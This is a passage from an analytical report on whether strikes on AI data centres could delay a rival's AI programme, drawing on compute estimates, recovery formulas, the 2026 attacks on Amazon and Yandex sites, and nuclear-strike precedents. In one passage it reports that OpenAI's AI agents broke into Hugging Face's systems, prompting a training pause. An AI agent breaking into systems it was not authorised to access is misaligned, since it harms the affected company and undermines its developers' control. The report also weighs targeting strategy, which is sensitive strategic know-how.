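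Model size is the bigger uncertainty. A trillion-weight model is more than 80 times as large as the one Google DeepMind trained across four regions. In its paper, the company cites a larger example, Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model pretrained over the internet. It also reports that decoupled training compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but the main evidence comes from models with 2 to 9 billion weights. Nobody outside the leading companies can say whether the trend continues in models 100 times larger.

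After a strike, a developer doesn't need its training run to continue at full efficiency. If the alternative is to wait a year for a new cluster, even a method that wastes a fifth of the remaining chips' work would be worth using. In peacetime, the developer could train at one site for convenience, while keeping a checkpoint elsewhere and software ready to resume across its other sites. An attacker would therefore have to consider what the developer could do with those other sites, even if Epoch AI is right that most runs will stay in a single data centre for the next two years.

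## Counts of computing capacity and how fast it is replaced

A developer's capacity to keep working after a strike on one site depends on how much of its computing is at its other sites. Researchers have estimated the computing capacity of the world, individual countries and the largest developers, usually in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. By these estimates, one site can hold close to half of a large developer's computing, but no more than a few per cent of the American total.

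### Countries and owners

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) draws on records of about 500 large AI systems. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset, and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the total, up from 40% in 2019.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so it can greatly overstate a single system's share. The largest system, an xAI cluster of 200,000 chips, made up 24% of the American total in the data, but its real share was probably between 2% and 5% once missing systems are counted. Pilz and colleagues trust their country shares more because they could check them against other data.

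Epoch AI's newer estimates are based on chip sales and trade records, so they don't require locating each data centre. Epoch AI finds that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were working by then if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

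Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of this computing capacity, by Epoch AI's count. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so a list of owners doesn't show which developer would be affected by the loss of a particular site.

### What one site holds

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing each of five leading developers used at the end of 2025:

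| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million, or 38% of a working total of 16 million.

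Anthropic's largest campus had about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 42% of the median estimate of the company's total (29% to 59% across the confidence interval). xAI was more concentrated, with about 550,000 at two sites, or 89% of its total. If the United States had 72% of the world's working chips, Anthropic's campus held about 4% of American computing capacity and xAI's two sites together held about 5%.

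By late November 2026 the largest site held about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Nobody has published a matching total for its owner, SpaceXAI, but the company had only one other large data centre and little capacity elsewhere. This suggests that the site holds about three-quarters of what SpaceXAI owns, though the company rents part of the site to Anthropic. If the world's stock grew about as fast in 2026 as in 2025, the site has 3% or 4% of the American total. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but the total has grown almost as quickly, so the largest site's share has probably stayed about the same.

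An attacker would have to destroy many sites to greatly reduce America's total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 large American sites in November 2025. That was about 15% of the world's capacity, which implies about 21% of America's. An attacker would have to destroy about 86% of American capacity to bring it down to China's level.

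The national total matters because developers can use one another's chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, from xAI. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025. If direct rivals will make such a deal in peacetime, a developer that lost its main site could probably rent chips elsewhere, especially with its government's help. But it would have to displace other customers. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026, which suggests that few chips were idle.

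### How well the counts cover China

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, which matches a 10% share of the 20 million sold worldwide. This is only weak confirmation, because both figures come from Epoch AI and may share errors. The estimate for smuggled capacity ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the estimate for the rest of China's capacity is right, the country's total was between 1.6 and 2.9 million.

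Owners of smuggled chips have reason to keep them secret. Pilz and colleagues found only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia had designed for legal sale in China, although they think they captured 10–20% of China's computing overall. Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, and some give one figure for several sites. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

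The few Chinese sites that researchers have measured are small by American standards. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 78,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, according to Epoch AI, and 4% of China's estimated total at the end of 2025. That total would fill about 25 sites of this size. An attacker who had found 10 of them wouldn't know whether the remaining chips were in 15 similar sites or hundreds of smaller ones.

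Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Epoch AI excludes these chips from its smuggling estimate and notes that American rules generally permit such rentals. A strike on Chinese territory wouldn't damage those chips, though the United States could try to stop Chinese customers from using them.

### Research, final runs and serving

A developer that loses a training cluster can turn serving chips to training, so the size of its serving fleet matters. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training, $1 billion on computing for research and $1.8 billion on serving, so serving took 31% of the total. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of research and development spending, which implies about 7% of total computing spending. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* warns that such figures come from press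 reports of OpenAI's projections and that it is unclear what the separate research item covers.

OpenAI split its computing about evenly between R&D and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing that year and about $2.7 billion, or 40% of the total, on serving.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing, 50 for research and development and 50 for serving, and a strike destroys 60. If it uses the remaining 40 units for research, its research computing falls by only 20%. That would probably still be enough for the next final training run. At a tenth of the old annual research budget, the run would need 5 units for a year, or about 20 units for 90 days. The developer would have to cut its experiments severely during those 90 days.

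The company would also have to stop serving its customers. OpenAI has about a billion users, and the revenue helps pay for more chips, so a company would be reluctant to do this for long, though a government that believed it was in a race for superintelligence might insist on it.

Not every serving chip is good for training. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, has a seventh of the H100's raw speed but can match it on some serving tasks because the H20's memory is fast. It would be much worse at training. Serving clusters may also lack the fast internal network that training needs. Pilz and colleagues think operators could fix this easily, usually for 10–20% of the system's cost, but they don't say how long the work would take.

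Forecasters disagree about whether the serving share will keep growing. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency report that says energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference" (serving). It also cites an earlier report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that found the trend unclear, since high demand might lead developers to train larger models. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will use most of its computing in 2027 for automated research, experiments and synthetic data. The developer would then have fewer serving chips to convert, but more research it could postpone in favour of a final run.

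### The recovery calculation

Pilz and colleagues' data show the largest systems growing about 2.5 times a year since 2019. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows about the same growth since 2024 in the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter. How long would a programme whose capacity grows at this rate take to recover from a strike?

Let its capacity be 1 on the day of the strike, let $g = 2.5$ be its yearly growth, and let the strike destroy a share $x$. If the programme still receives every chip it was going to receive, its capacity after $t$ years is $g^t - x$. It gets back to 1 after

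$$t = \frac{\ln(1+x)}{\ln g}.$$

But a programme that has lost chips may also have lost the revenue and investors it needs to buy more. If its growth is proportional to what survives, its capacity is $(1-x)g^t$, and it gets back to 1 after

$$t = \frac{-\ln(1-x)}{\ln g}.$$

If it can't get any new chips, it never recovers.

| Share destroyed | New supply unaffected | Growth proportional to what survives | Supply cut off |
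|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 months | 4 months | Never |
| 50% | 5 months | 9 months | Never |
| 90% | 8 months | 2.5 years | Never |
| 100% | 9 months | Never | Never |

If the supply of chips is unaffected, a programme that loses every chip is back to its old size in nine months, because at this rate of growth it would have received that many new chips in that time anyway. An attacker who needs a longer delay has to disrupt the supply of chips or strike again, since destroying more data centres in one attack can't extend the delay past nine months.

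Recovery time depends heavily on the growth rate. OpenAI's computing capacity grew fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. At that rate, and with supply unaffected, it would recover from a 50% loss in three and a half months and from a 90% loss in under six. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the same recoveries would take 12 and 19 months. An attack would therefore cause a longer delay if the current construction boom had ended.

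A programme that has regained its old capacity can still be behind its original schedule. If it loses half its capacity but its supply is unaffected, a year after the strike it has 2.0 units of computing instead of the planned 2.5, and is about three months behind. The delay keeps shrinking as new chips make the lost capacity a smaller share of the total. If growth is instead proportional to the capacity that survived, the programme stays nine months behind for as long as the trend lasts.

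### Chips, buildings and power

The case in which supply is unaffected is fairly realistic for chips, at least for an American developer, because a strike on data centres would not damage the chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, so manufacturers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents that year, enough to replace OpenAI's fleet every seven weeks. Supply has since grown. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips, according to Epoch AI. To get replacements, a developer would have to outbid other buyers or have a government that could give it priority.

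This supply would be much less secure in a wider war. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks the supply of advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging that joins the pieces of a chip together. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the wafers and does the packaging for leading American designers. If a conflict over AI became a conflict over Taiwan, developers in several countries could lose their supply at once. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, so China would probably suffer more.

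New chips also need a building with power and cooling. If one is ready, installation is quick. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months after receiving hardware to start earning money from it, and by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. Building the largest sites from empty land takes up to two years, so the wait for replacement buildings could delay recovery long after the new chips had arrived.

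The length of the delay would depend on what was already under construction. The developer could put its new chips in buildings that were due to open anyway, but those buildings were meant for chips that it or other companies had already ordered. A strike that destroyed both chips and buildings might therefore leave a developer with replacement chips and nowhere to install them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists planned sites of up to 2,263 megawatts, more than twice the present record, but they are not due for completion until 2028.

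Power may be the hardest part of rebuilding to speed up. Brookings notes that a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States, although the country is among the fastest in the world at providing power. Some developers avoid the wait by building their own power plants, but turbines are also in short supply. Permits and local opposition cause further delays. In an emergency, a government could override the permit process, but it would still face the turbine shortage. Brookings calls training clusters "costly and slow to reconstitute", which is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't estimate how long rebuilding would take.

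Technical progress makes replacement somewhat easier. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the speed of the chips in leading systems grew about 1.6-fold each year, and the systems' computing per watt grew about 1.34-fold. A developer that rebuilt a year after a strike could therefore match its old cluster with about 63% as many chips and 75% as much power.

Whether money would limit growth depends on who bears the loss. A cloud company that owned the destroyed chips might demand higher prices, and investors might avoid a developer that a foreign power had just bombed. Recovery would then be closer to the column for growth proportional to what survives. But the industry was already spending close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, and a government that could finance a war could afford to replace a cluster that had cost xAI an estimated $7 billion. The slower recovery is therefore more plausible for a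 company without state support than for a state-backed programme.

### Export controls

China is closer to the case in which supply is cut off. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's own supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

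A Chinese programme that lost half its chips could therefore struggle to replace them from domestic production, and its recovery would depend a good deal on American export policy. A January 2026 rule lets Nvidia apply for licences to sell its H200 chip in China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 has about the same raw speed as an H100, so a million of them could replace half of the 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing capacity than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

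If the United States attacked China's data centres, it would presumably stop legal chip exports to China on the same day. Smugglers might continue, but they have taken several years to bring in a third of China's stock and would face much closer scrutiny. A third country that attacked the data centres would have no such control over China's chip supply. Yandex, in Russia, also has trouble replacing its chips.

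Chinese developers could train on domestic chips if they had to. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that they prefer Western chips, partly because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented, but that they can accept higher costs when Western chips are hard to get. A Chinese programme that lost 90% of its computing capacity could therefore continue with the remaining 10% and whatever Huawei made, but it might take years to return to its old level.

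### A cheaper second attempt

The computing needed for a given result falls as researchers find better methods, so a developer that has to repeat a training run needs less computing the second time. If the repeat needs a fraction $e$ of the original computing, the repeated part of the run takes $e(T-s)/f$ days on a cluster working at a fraction $f$ of the old speed.

Researchers dispute how quickly $e$ falls, partly because it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from the effects of better data and of copying other companies' models. As an illustration, suppose a developer loses all the work from a 90-day run and, 8 months later, has a new cluster half as fast as the old one. Repeating the run would take 90 days if the computing needed halves every 8 months, 127 days if it halves every 16 months, and 180 days if methods do not improve.

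Evidence from smaller models suggests fairly rapid progress. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that abilities found only in frontier models will be widely available in less than a year, including in open models that can run on a personal computer. Some of that progress may not come from better methods, since small models can learn from the output of large ones. But a developer repeating a lost run could also train on such output if it still had an earlier model or access to someone else's.

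Experiments are harder to avoid. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that followers can't skip this work by copying the leaders, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend heavily on experiments. A developer that has lost only its chips is better off than these followers because it still has its own results. But it would want to improve on its old model, and it would need chips to run the new experiments for that.

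Improved methods help the victim's rivals as well, so a cheaper second attempt shortens the delay but doesn't by itself restore a lost lead.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Estimates of the gap in AI between the United States and China range from almost nothing to less than a year. Wildeford and Delaney put it at about six months in 2025. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as level with a group of advanced democracies in AI models, but well behind them in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Epoch AI's expectation about widely available models suggests an upper limit of about a year, though it concerns the spread of abilities in general, not China in particular.

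Only an enormous strike could set the leader back six months. The recovery formulas imply that a six-month setback to America's total computing requires destroying 58% of it if supply is unaffected, or 37% if growth is proportional to what survives. The 13 large sites in Epoch's 2025 count held about 21%. A strike on a single developer could be much smaller, but it would leave the other four leading developers with most of the computing in the table. Some of them may be only months behind the developer that was hit, so the strike would change which American company leads.

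These comparisons equate a month's delay in computing with a month's delay in AI capability. This probably overstates the effect of a strike, since a developer would use its surviving chips for its most valuable work.

The numbers favour an American attack on China much more. China has about a seventh as much computing capacity as the United States, which controls the export of the best chips and could keep China from replacing its losses for years. But the United States is already ahead in computing capacity and probably in models, so it would have less to gain from a strike than a state about to lose the race.

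## Strikes on data centres in 2026

Large data centres came under attack in two wars in 2026. Iran struck Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March, and Ukraine struck three of Yandex's sites in Russia in October. None of these sites held a frontier training cluster, and neither attacker appears to have timed a strike to a training run. The attacks are therefore poor evidence about the replication window, but much better evidence about $R$, the time an owner needs to restore capacity, and about which data survive.

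### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Early in the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Connor Martin describes the aftermath in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Amazon rents out storage and computing from such sites, so both the company and its customers had to recover.

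In September, about six months after the strikes, Amazon told customers that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the sites, making the loss permanent. Amazon said that most customers were working again in other regions, after restoring backups or copying data that they could still reach.

Some members of that last group apparently made their copies after the strike. A damaged site may still hold readable data, so a developer without an off-site copy might be able to recover a checkpoint from it. An attacker who stops the chips therefore can't be sure of having destroyed the run's work.

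Amazon has promised to replace the damaged equipment, which will restore capacity at those sites but won't bring back the data. An AI developer that lost its only copy of its training state would have nothing to load onto the new chips. If it had an off-site copy, it would still need another cluster to keep training while the damaged one was replaced. That is a harder problem than most of Amazon's customers faced, because an online shop can move to spare servers in another region, but few regions are likely to have an idle frontier training cluster.

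### Three Yandex sites in four days

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine and a large share of its everyday digital services, including taxis, payments and cloud computing. Ukrainian drones struck its data centres in Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. According to the newspaper Kommersant, the Sasovo and Vladimir sites stopped completely and several modules failed in Kaluga. Yandex had previously called the Kaluga site its most powerful data centre in Russia, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). Martin describes the attacks as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres.

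Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) counts six Yandex data centres, so Ukraine had hit half of them within four days. The first strike affected users fairly little. UA.News' *Satellite images have captured damage to Yandex's data center in Russia* reports that Yandex's main services were working as usual that day, though some might be unavailable, and that the company asked cloud customers to move their traffic to its other zones. After the third strike, people across Russia had trouble paying in shops, ordering food and opening their photographs. UA.News also lists disruption in Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia.

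UA.News, citing the Russian outlet The Bell, reports an explanation for this from a person familiar with Yandex's systems. Losing one data centre need not be critical, but losing two causes serious problems, and losing three can threaten the main services. The rough formula $xB$ misses this effect because it assumes that a programme loses work in proportion to the capacity destroyed. A company with spare capacity may barely notice the first loss but have nothing left to absorb the third.

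Satellite images confirm serious damage to the buildings. RBC-Ukraine reports that the Russian news outlet Agentstvo concluded from Airbus images taken on 12 October that fire had damaged a third of the Sasovo building. Teraz.sk's *Satelitná snímka potvrdila zásah piatich budov Yandexu vo Vladimire* (2026) says that an image confirms hits on five buildings at Vladimir, and the Ukrainian agency UNN reports that at least half the buildings there were damaged. These images cannot show what happened to the machines inside.

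Yandex's own announcements give the best record of the recovery:

| Date | Days after first strike | State of recovery, according to Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | 12 | Main functions of the advertising service work again |
| 23 October | 15 | Key cloud services work; customers can reach 90.47% of their cloud data; a new site opens |
| 26 October | 18 | The three supercomputers have left their old sites and are awaiting restart at new ones |
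| 10 November | 33 | Customers can reach 97.16% of their cloud data |
| 18 November | 41 | Last day of the disruption to the cloud platform |
| 30 November | 53 | Users can reach 99.99% of the files in the storage service |

The new cloud zone took 13 days to open. Konstantin Kramlikh, who leads infrastructure development at Yandex Cloud, said that such work usually takes months, according to the business newspaper Vedomosti. This $R$ is far shorter than the two years that a very large site takes to build, but Yandex did not have to build from scratch. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said that the company had moved key systems to reserve sites prepared in advance and that his ministry had helped it find more, according to ServerNews. Yandex told investors that it needed no extra capital spending because it had already bought reserve capacity and equipment, according to CNews.

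A well-prepared company therefore took roughly thirteen days to bring into use capacity it had already prepared. A frontier developer would need a much larger reserve. The speed of the recovery suggests that an attacker should look at a rival's spare buildings and stored equipment before estimating a delay, since satellite counts of working data centres could easily miss both.

Yandex still paid a considerable price. It withdrew its revenue and profit forecasts for 2026, and it charged cloud customers nothing for October.

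### The data that did not come back

Yandex Cloud can't recover 2.84% of its customers' data. The company blames critical equipment damage together with the lack of any backup on its platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing, according to ПРАЙМ's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ более чем к 97% данных в Yandex Cloud* (2026).

The figure understates how destructive the strikes were, because it is a share of all customer data in Yandex Cloud, including data at sites that Ukraine never hit. If the damaged sites held a third of the total, for example, the loss there would be about 8.5%, and higher among customers without backups. A developer that kept its only checkpoints at one of these sites would have faced a substantial risk of losing them, but might well have recovered them.

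Yandex's consumer storage service, Disk, fared better because it kept copies of each file at different sites. By 30 November the company had confirmed no cases in which every copy of a file was lost. But recovery took several weeks, according to Alexander Zinchenko, chief technology officer of the division that runs Disk, because engineers had to reassemble racks of drives and then restore damaged fragments of files.

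A checkpoint could also survive a strike but be slow to recover. The lost work $t-s$ in the delay formula includes only work that is permanently lost. If the newest checkpoint is on drives that engineers need three weeks to reassemble, the developer can wait for it or go back to an older copy stored elsewhere. Going back makes sense if the older copy is less than three weeks old and a cluster is ready. Frequent off-site copies therefore protect against slow recovery as well as loss.

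### Were the training machines damaged?

The three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train models were at the sites that had stopped completely. According to Vedomosti, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo and Galushkin was at Vladimir. Ukraine had therefore put all three out of use within four days, whether or not it had damaged them.

Yandex's three supercomputers are small by the standards of the leading developers. Yandex's *Supercomputers* lists 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips for Chervonenkis, the largest. An A100 has about a third of an H100's speed for training. If the other two machines have about the same ratio of chips to measured speed, the three together are equivalent to about 1,200 H100s. That is a little more than the cluster on which Ai2 trained Olmo 3, and about a thousandth of the world's largest site. The three machines also work independently, so a single training run could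 not easily have used them all.

The first damage estimates were alarming. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) summarises an investigation by T-invariant, an independent science publication. By this account, cleaning the servers could take up to half a year and replacing damaged chips would take years. The headline presents a setback of years as fact.

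The specialists had been more careful. T-invariant's earlier report said only that Yandex's supercomputers might be out of action. Jauns.lv's *Ukrainas dronu triecienos cietušo "Yandex" superdatoru atjaunošana varētu prasīt vairākus gadus* relays experts' estimates from the Russian channel TV Rain that recovery would take at least half a year if the machines needed only cleaning, and one to three years if explosions or fire had reached them. Nobody outside Yandex knew whether they had.

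Yandex first commented on 26 October. It said the machines were undamaged and that it had removed them from their old locations and was installing them at new ones, where they would again support its services and train language models. The company told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that it would put the three clusters at different sites.

Yandex had obvious reasons to reassure its investors and customers, and no Russian company would want to publicise a Ukrainian success. On the first day, according to 24 Kanal, it couldn't yet confirm that the equipment at Sasovo was recoverable. It then waited 18 days before commenting on the supercomputers. No independent inspector is publicly known to have seen them since.

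Yandex's account is still plausible. If fire damaged a third of the Sasovo building, two supercomputers could have stood in the rest of it. Yandex has also admitted critical damage to equipment and permanent losses of customers' data, so it wasn't denying everything. The experts' estimate of a setback of years wasn't evidence that the machines had burned. Yandex's statement is more likely to be roughly right than that estimate, though machines it called "undamaged" could still have needed a good deal of work.

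The length of the delay depends heavily on whether the pessimists were right about fire. Even on Yandex's account, the Sasovo machines were idle for at least 18 days and the Vladimir machine for at least 15. If the company restarts them all at New Year, the Sasovo machines will have lost about 12 weeks. If the pessimists were right, the loss would be one to three years. The visible damage to the roof is consistent with either result. To learn whether it had caused a delay of three months or three years, an attacker would have had to find out what happened inside the buildings, and Ukraine's government may still not know.

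According to CNews, Yandex gave no restart date in October, and there seems to have been no public sign by early December that training had resumed. Judging by Vedomosti's summary, the company's 2 December broadcast about the recovery dealt mainly with storage, cloud customers, payments and taxis.

A new Yandex model wouldn't settle the matter either, because the company can train on other hardware, including the servers it switches from answering requests to training at night. Independent proof would probably require an inspection or a detailed technical report on a run that used the three machines.

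### No test of a lost run

Yandex has not said publicly whether the supercomputers were in the middle of a training run on 8 October, or where any checkpoints were stored. So the loss of months of training can't be confirmed or ruled out.

One finished model was certainly safe from the strikes. On 21 September, 17 days before the first strike, Yandex openly published Alice AI Foundation LLM, CNews reported. This was the pretrained version of its new language model, with 80 billion weights, of which only 3 billion are active for any one request. Anyone could download it, so even if every Yandex data centre had been destroyed, Yandex could have recovered the weights from someone else's copy.

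An attacker would have had to strike much earlier to destroy this model before the first copy got out. Nothing suggests that Ukraine was trying to do this. Disrupting daily life in Russia was reason enough to attack, and President Volodymyr Zelensky suggested another benefit, a fall in bot activity on social media, though others soon disputed this.

Yandex restored payments and transfers first, followed by credit products and transaction histories. Cloud customers had their key services back three days before Yandex announced that the supercomputers were being installed in their new locations. The strikes that stopped Yandex's training also left millions of people unable to use its services, so the company seems to have felt pressure to restore those services first, rather than being free to switch serving chips to training.

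After a strike on a general cloud company, AI training would have to compete with banks, shops and hospitals for the remaining capacity, and the company might well give those customers priority for a while. That would lengthen the delay to training even if the training chips survived. A laboratory that does little besides AI would face less of this competition.

### Replacing chips under sanctions

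If the supercomputers had burned, Yandex would have struggled to replace them. Western sanctions prevent Russian companies from legally buying the chips they need, so replacements would have to come through unofficial importers. Experts cited by Jauns.lv called this extremely difficult and expensive, and said that worldwide shortages of chips and memory meant that money helped less than it used to. Martin also thought that Russia could not easily replace the A100s. He wrote ten days before Yandex's statement and expected the strikes to set back Russian AI, partly because he thought these chips had been lost.

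The age of Yandex's machines supports the argument. Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer entered the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, in 19th place in 2021. By June 2026 it had fallen to 101st, and the leader was about 102 times faster, according to the Russian news service NSN. T-invariant blames sanctions for the lack of new equipment. The ranking is imperfect evidence because entry is voluntary, and Yandex could have newer machines that it hasn't entered.

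In April, Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service claimed in *Data Centers in russia Are Failing En Masse* (2026) that old equipment was breaking down across Russia, and that sanctions and the costs of the war had left the country unable to replace it promptly and fully. Ukraine has every reason to make Russia's decline sound severe. The claim is also more about batteries, generators and cooling systems at small data centres than about AI chips, although a new cluster would need that equipment too.

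Sanctions only partly block purchases at this scale. Matching all three supercomputers would take about 1,200 H100s, or 150 servers with eight chips each. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought hundreds of times as much computing power into China. Jauns.lv mentions a Russian supercomputer, MGU-270, whose Nvidia chips reportedly came through Kazakhstan and China. A determined Russian state could probably gather 150 servers, slowly and at a high price. Smuggling in the hundreds of thousands of chips in a frontier cluster would take a much bigger operation than anyone has reported.

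So Russia comes closer than the United States to the case in which supply is cut off after a strike, but it is also where a long delay matters least to the AI race. Martin expected the strikes to have minimal effect on global competition because Russia was already far behind, by three to five years according to a university close to the Kremlin. Nobody has yet attacked a frontier programme's computers, where a delay of months could change who is ahead.

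### A stoppage that left the hardware intact

For comparison, OpenAI stopped some of its own training in August 2026. After its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. It kept its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its September account, *Path to Astra*.

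No chips had burned and no weights were missing. In the delay formula, the new cluster is the old one ($f = 1$) and no work is lost ($s = t$), so the delay to a paused run is the length of the pause. OpenAI could end the pause whenever it was satisfied with its safeguards. Yandex, by contrast, said its supercomputers were still out of service after 18 days, even though they were supposedly just as intact. Most of the extra time presumably went on moving the machines out of damaged sites and preparing another place for them.

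A small machine is also much easier to move. Chervonenkis has 199 servers. A cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight to a server, would have 12,500 and would need an empty building with an enormous power supply. If a strike wrecked its building but spared the chips, the developer might have to keep them in storage for months.

The OpenAI pause also shows that an attacker relying on threats would have to keep them credible for as long as it wanted the pause to last. The voluntary pause that MAIM's proponents hope for would kill no one and destroy no buildings, but the rival could resume almost at once. A strike that destroys hardware continues to delay the rival after the attack ends.

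### Dispersal and protection since the strikes

Since October, Yandex has been distributing its cloud capacity over new, independent locations in different parts of Russia, and it will keep adding more, according to ПРАЙМ. It is also placing its supercomputers at separate sites. Backups are now switched on by default for new virtual machines. Previously, customers had to ask for them.

A victim has good reason to disperse after a first strike, as Yandex is doing, and default backups should reduce the share of data that a second strike can destroy. Dispersal disrupts Yandex's training relatively little because its three supercomputers were already separate clusters. A developer that needs one huge cluster would lose more by dispersing, though the experiments with low-communication training suggest that the loss might not be very large.

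On 2 November Russian President Vladimir Putin signed a decree requiring all commercial data-centre operators to reserve 10% of their capacity for a "white list" of services, such as banking, that should stay available during attacks and internet shutdowns. The reserve wouldn't obviously help anyone to train a model after another strike, and it could make recovery harder for AI developers by leaving them less spare capacity to rent. The digital and defence ministries have also discussed how to protect companies' data centres.

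Ukraine's campaign continued after Yandex. On 14 October a drone hit a data centre in Balakovo belonging to Sber, Russia's largest bank, and on 18 October another hit a data centre of the internet company VK near St Petersburg. VK said that its services stayed available. According to Martin, the Sber site was still under construction, so damage there would reduce the bank's future computing capacity rather than its current capacity. An attacker trying to hold back a fast-growing AI programme would have to strike many sites under construction, because most of the computing capacity that the programme will have in two years hasn't been built yet.

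The strikes in the Gulf have made companies and governments reconsider where to build data centres. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. Martin argues that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google cannot reasonably promise customers that there won't be more strikes. Insurance has become more expensive. The Emirates are reportedly reviewing the plan for Stargate UAE, a vast AI campus that Iran had threatened by name. If investors move such a project elsewhere, Iran will have affected where future AI capacity is built without hitting the campus. But the chips meant for it could go to a safer country, in which case the threat would have changed the location of AI computing capacity more than the total amount.

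Both attackers were already at war when they chose these targets. Russia did not respond to the attacks on Yandex with nuclear weapons, but this does little to weaken Wildeford and Delaney's warning about retaliation. By October, Ukraine and Russia had been bombing each other for more than four years, and a burning data centre was one of thousands of losses. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre in peacetime would be the first attack of a war, and leaders would have to decide how to respond without knowing whether another missile was coming.

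## The record of strikes on nuclear programmes

Amazon and Yandex lost general-purpose data centres in wars fought for other reasons. Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent for compute denial, because the attacker usually wants to stop a technical project before it succeeds. The cases go back to 1942, and scholars have had decades to debate the older ones.

### Counting the attacks

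The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting cases after Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) describes their search for every attack on a nuclear facility since 1941, in war or peace, and for every known case in which a government seriously considered an attack but decided against it.

Their first study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010), covers the years to 2000 and uses a statistical model to estimate what makes a state attack, or seriously consider attacking, another state's nuclear programme. A history of violent conflict between the two states almost certainly raises the risk. The estimated effect is large, at 2.845 on the model's scale (standard error 1.006), but the 95% range runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the true effect could be modest or enormous.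 In 2020 another team reran the code on the same data and got the same numbers, which rules out a calculation error but adds no new cases.

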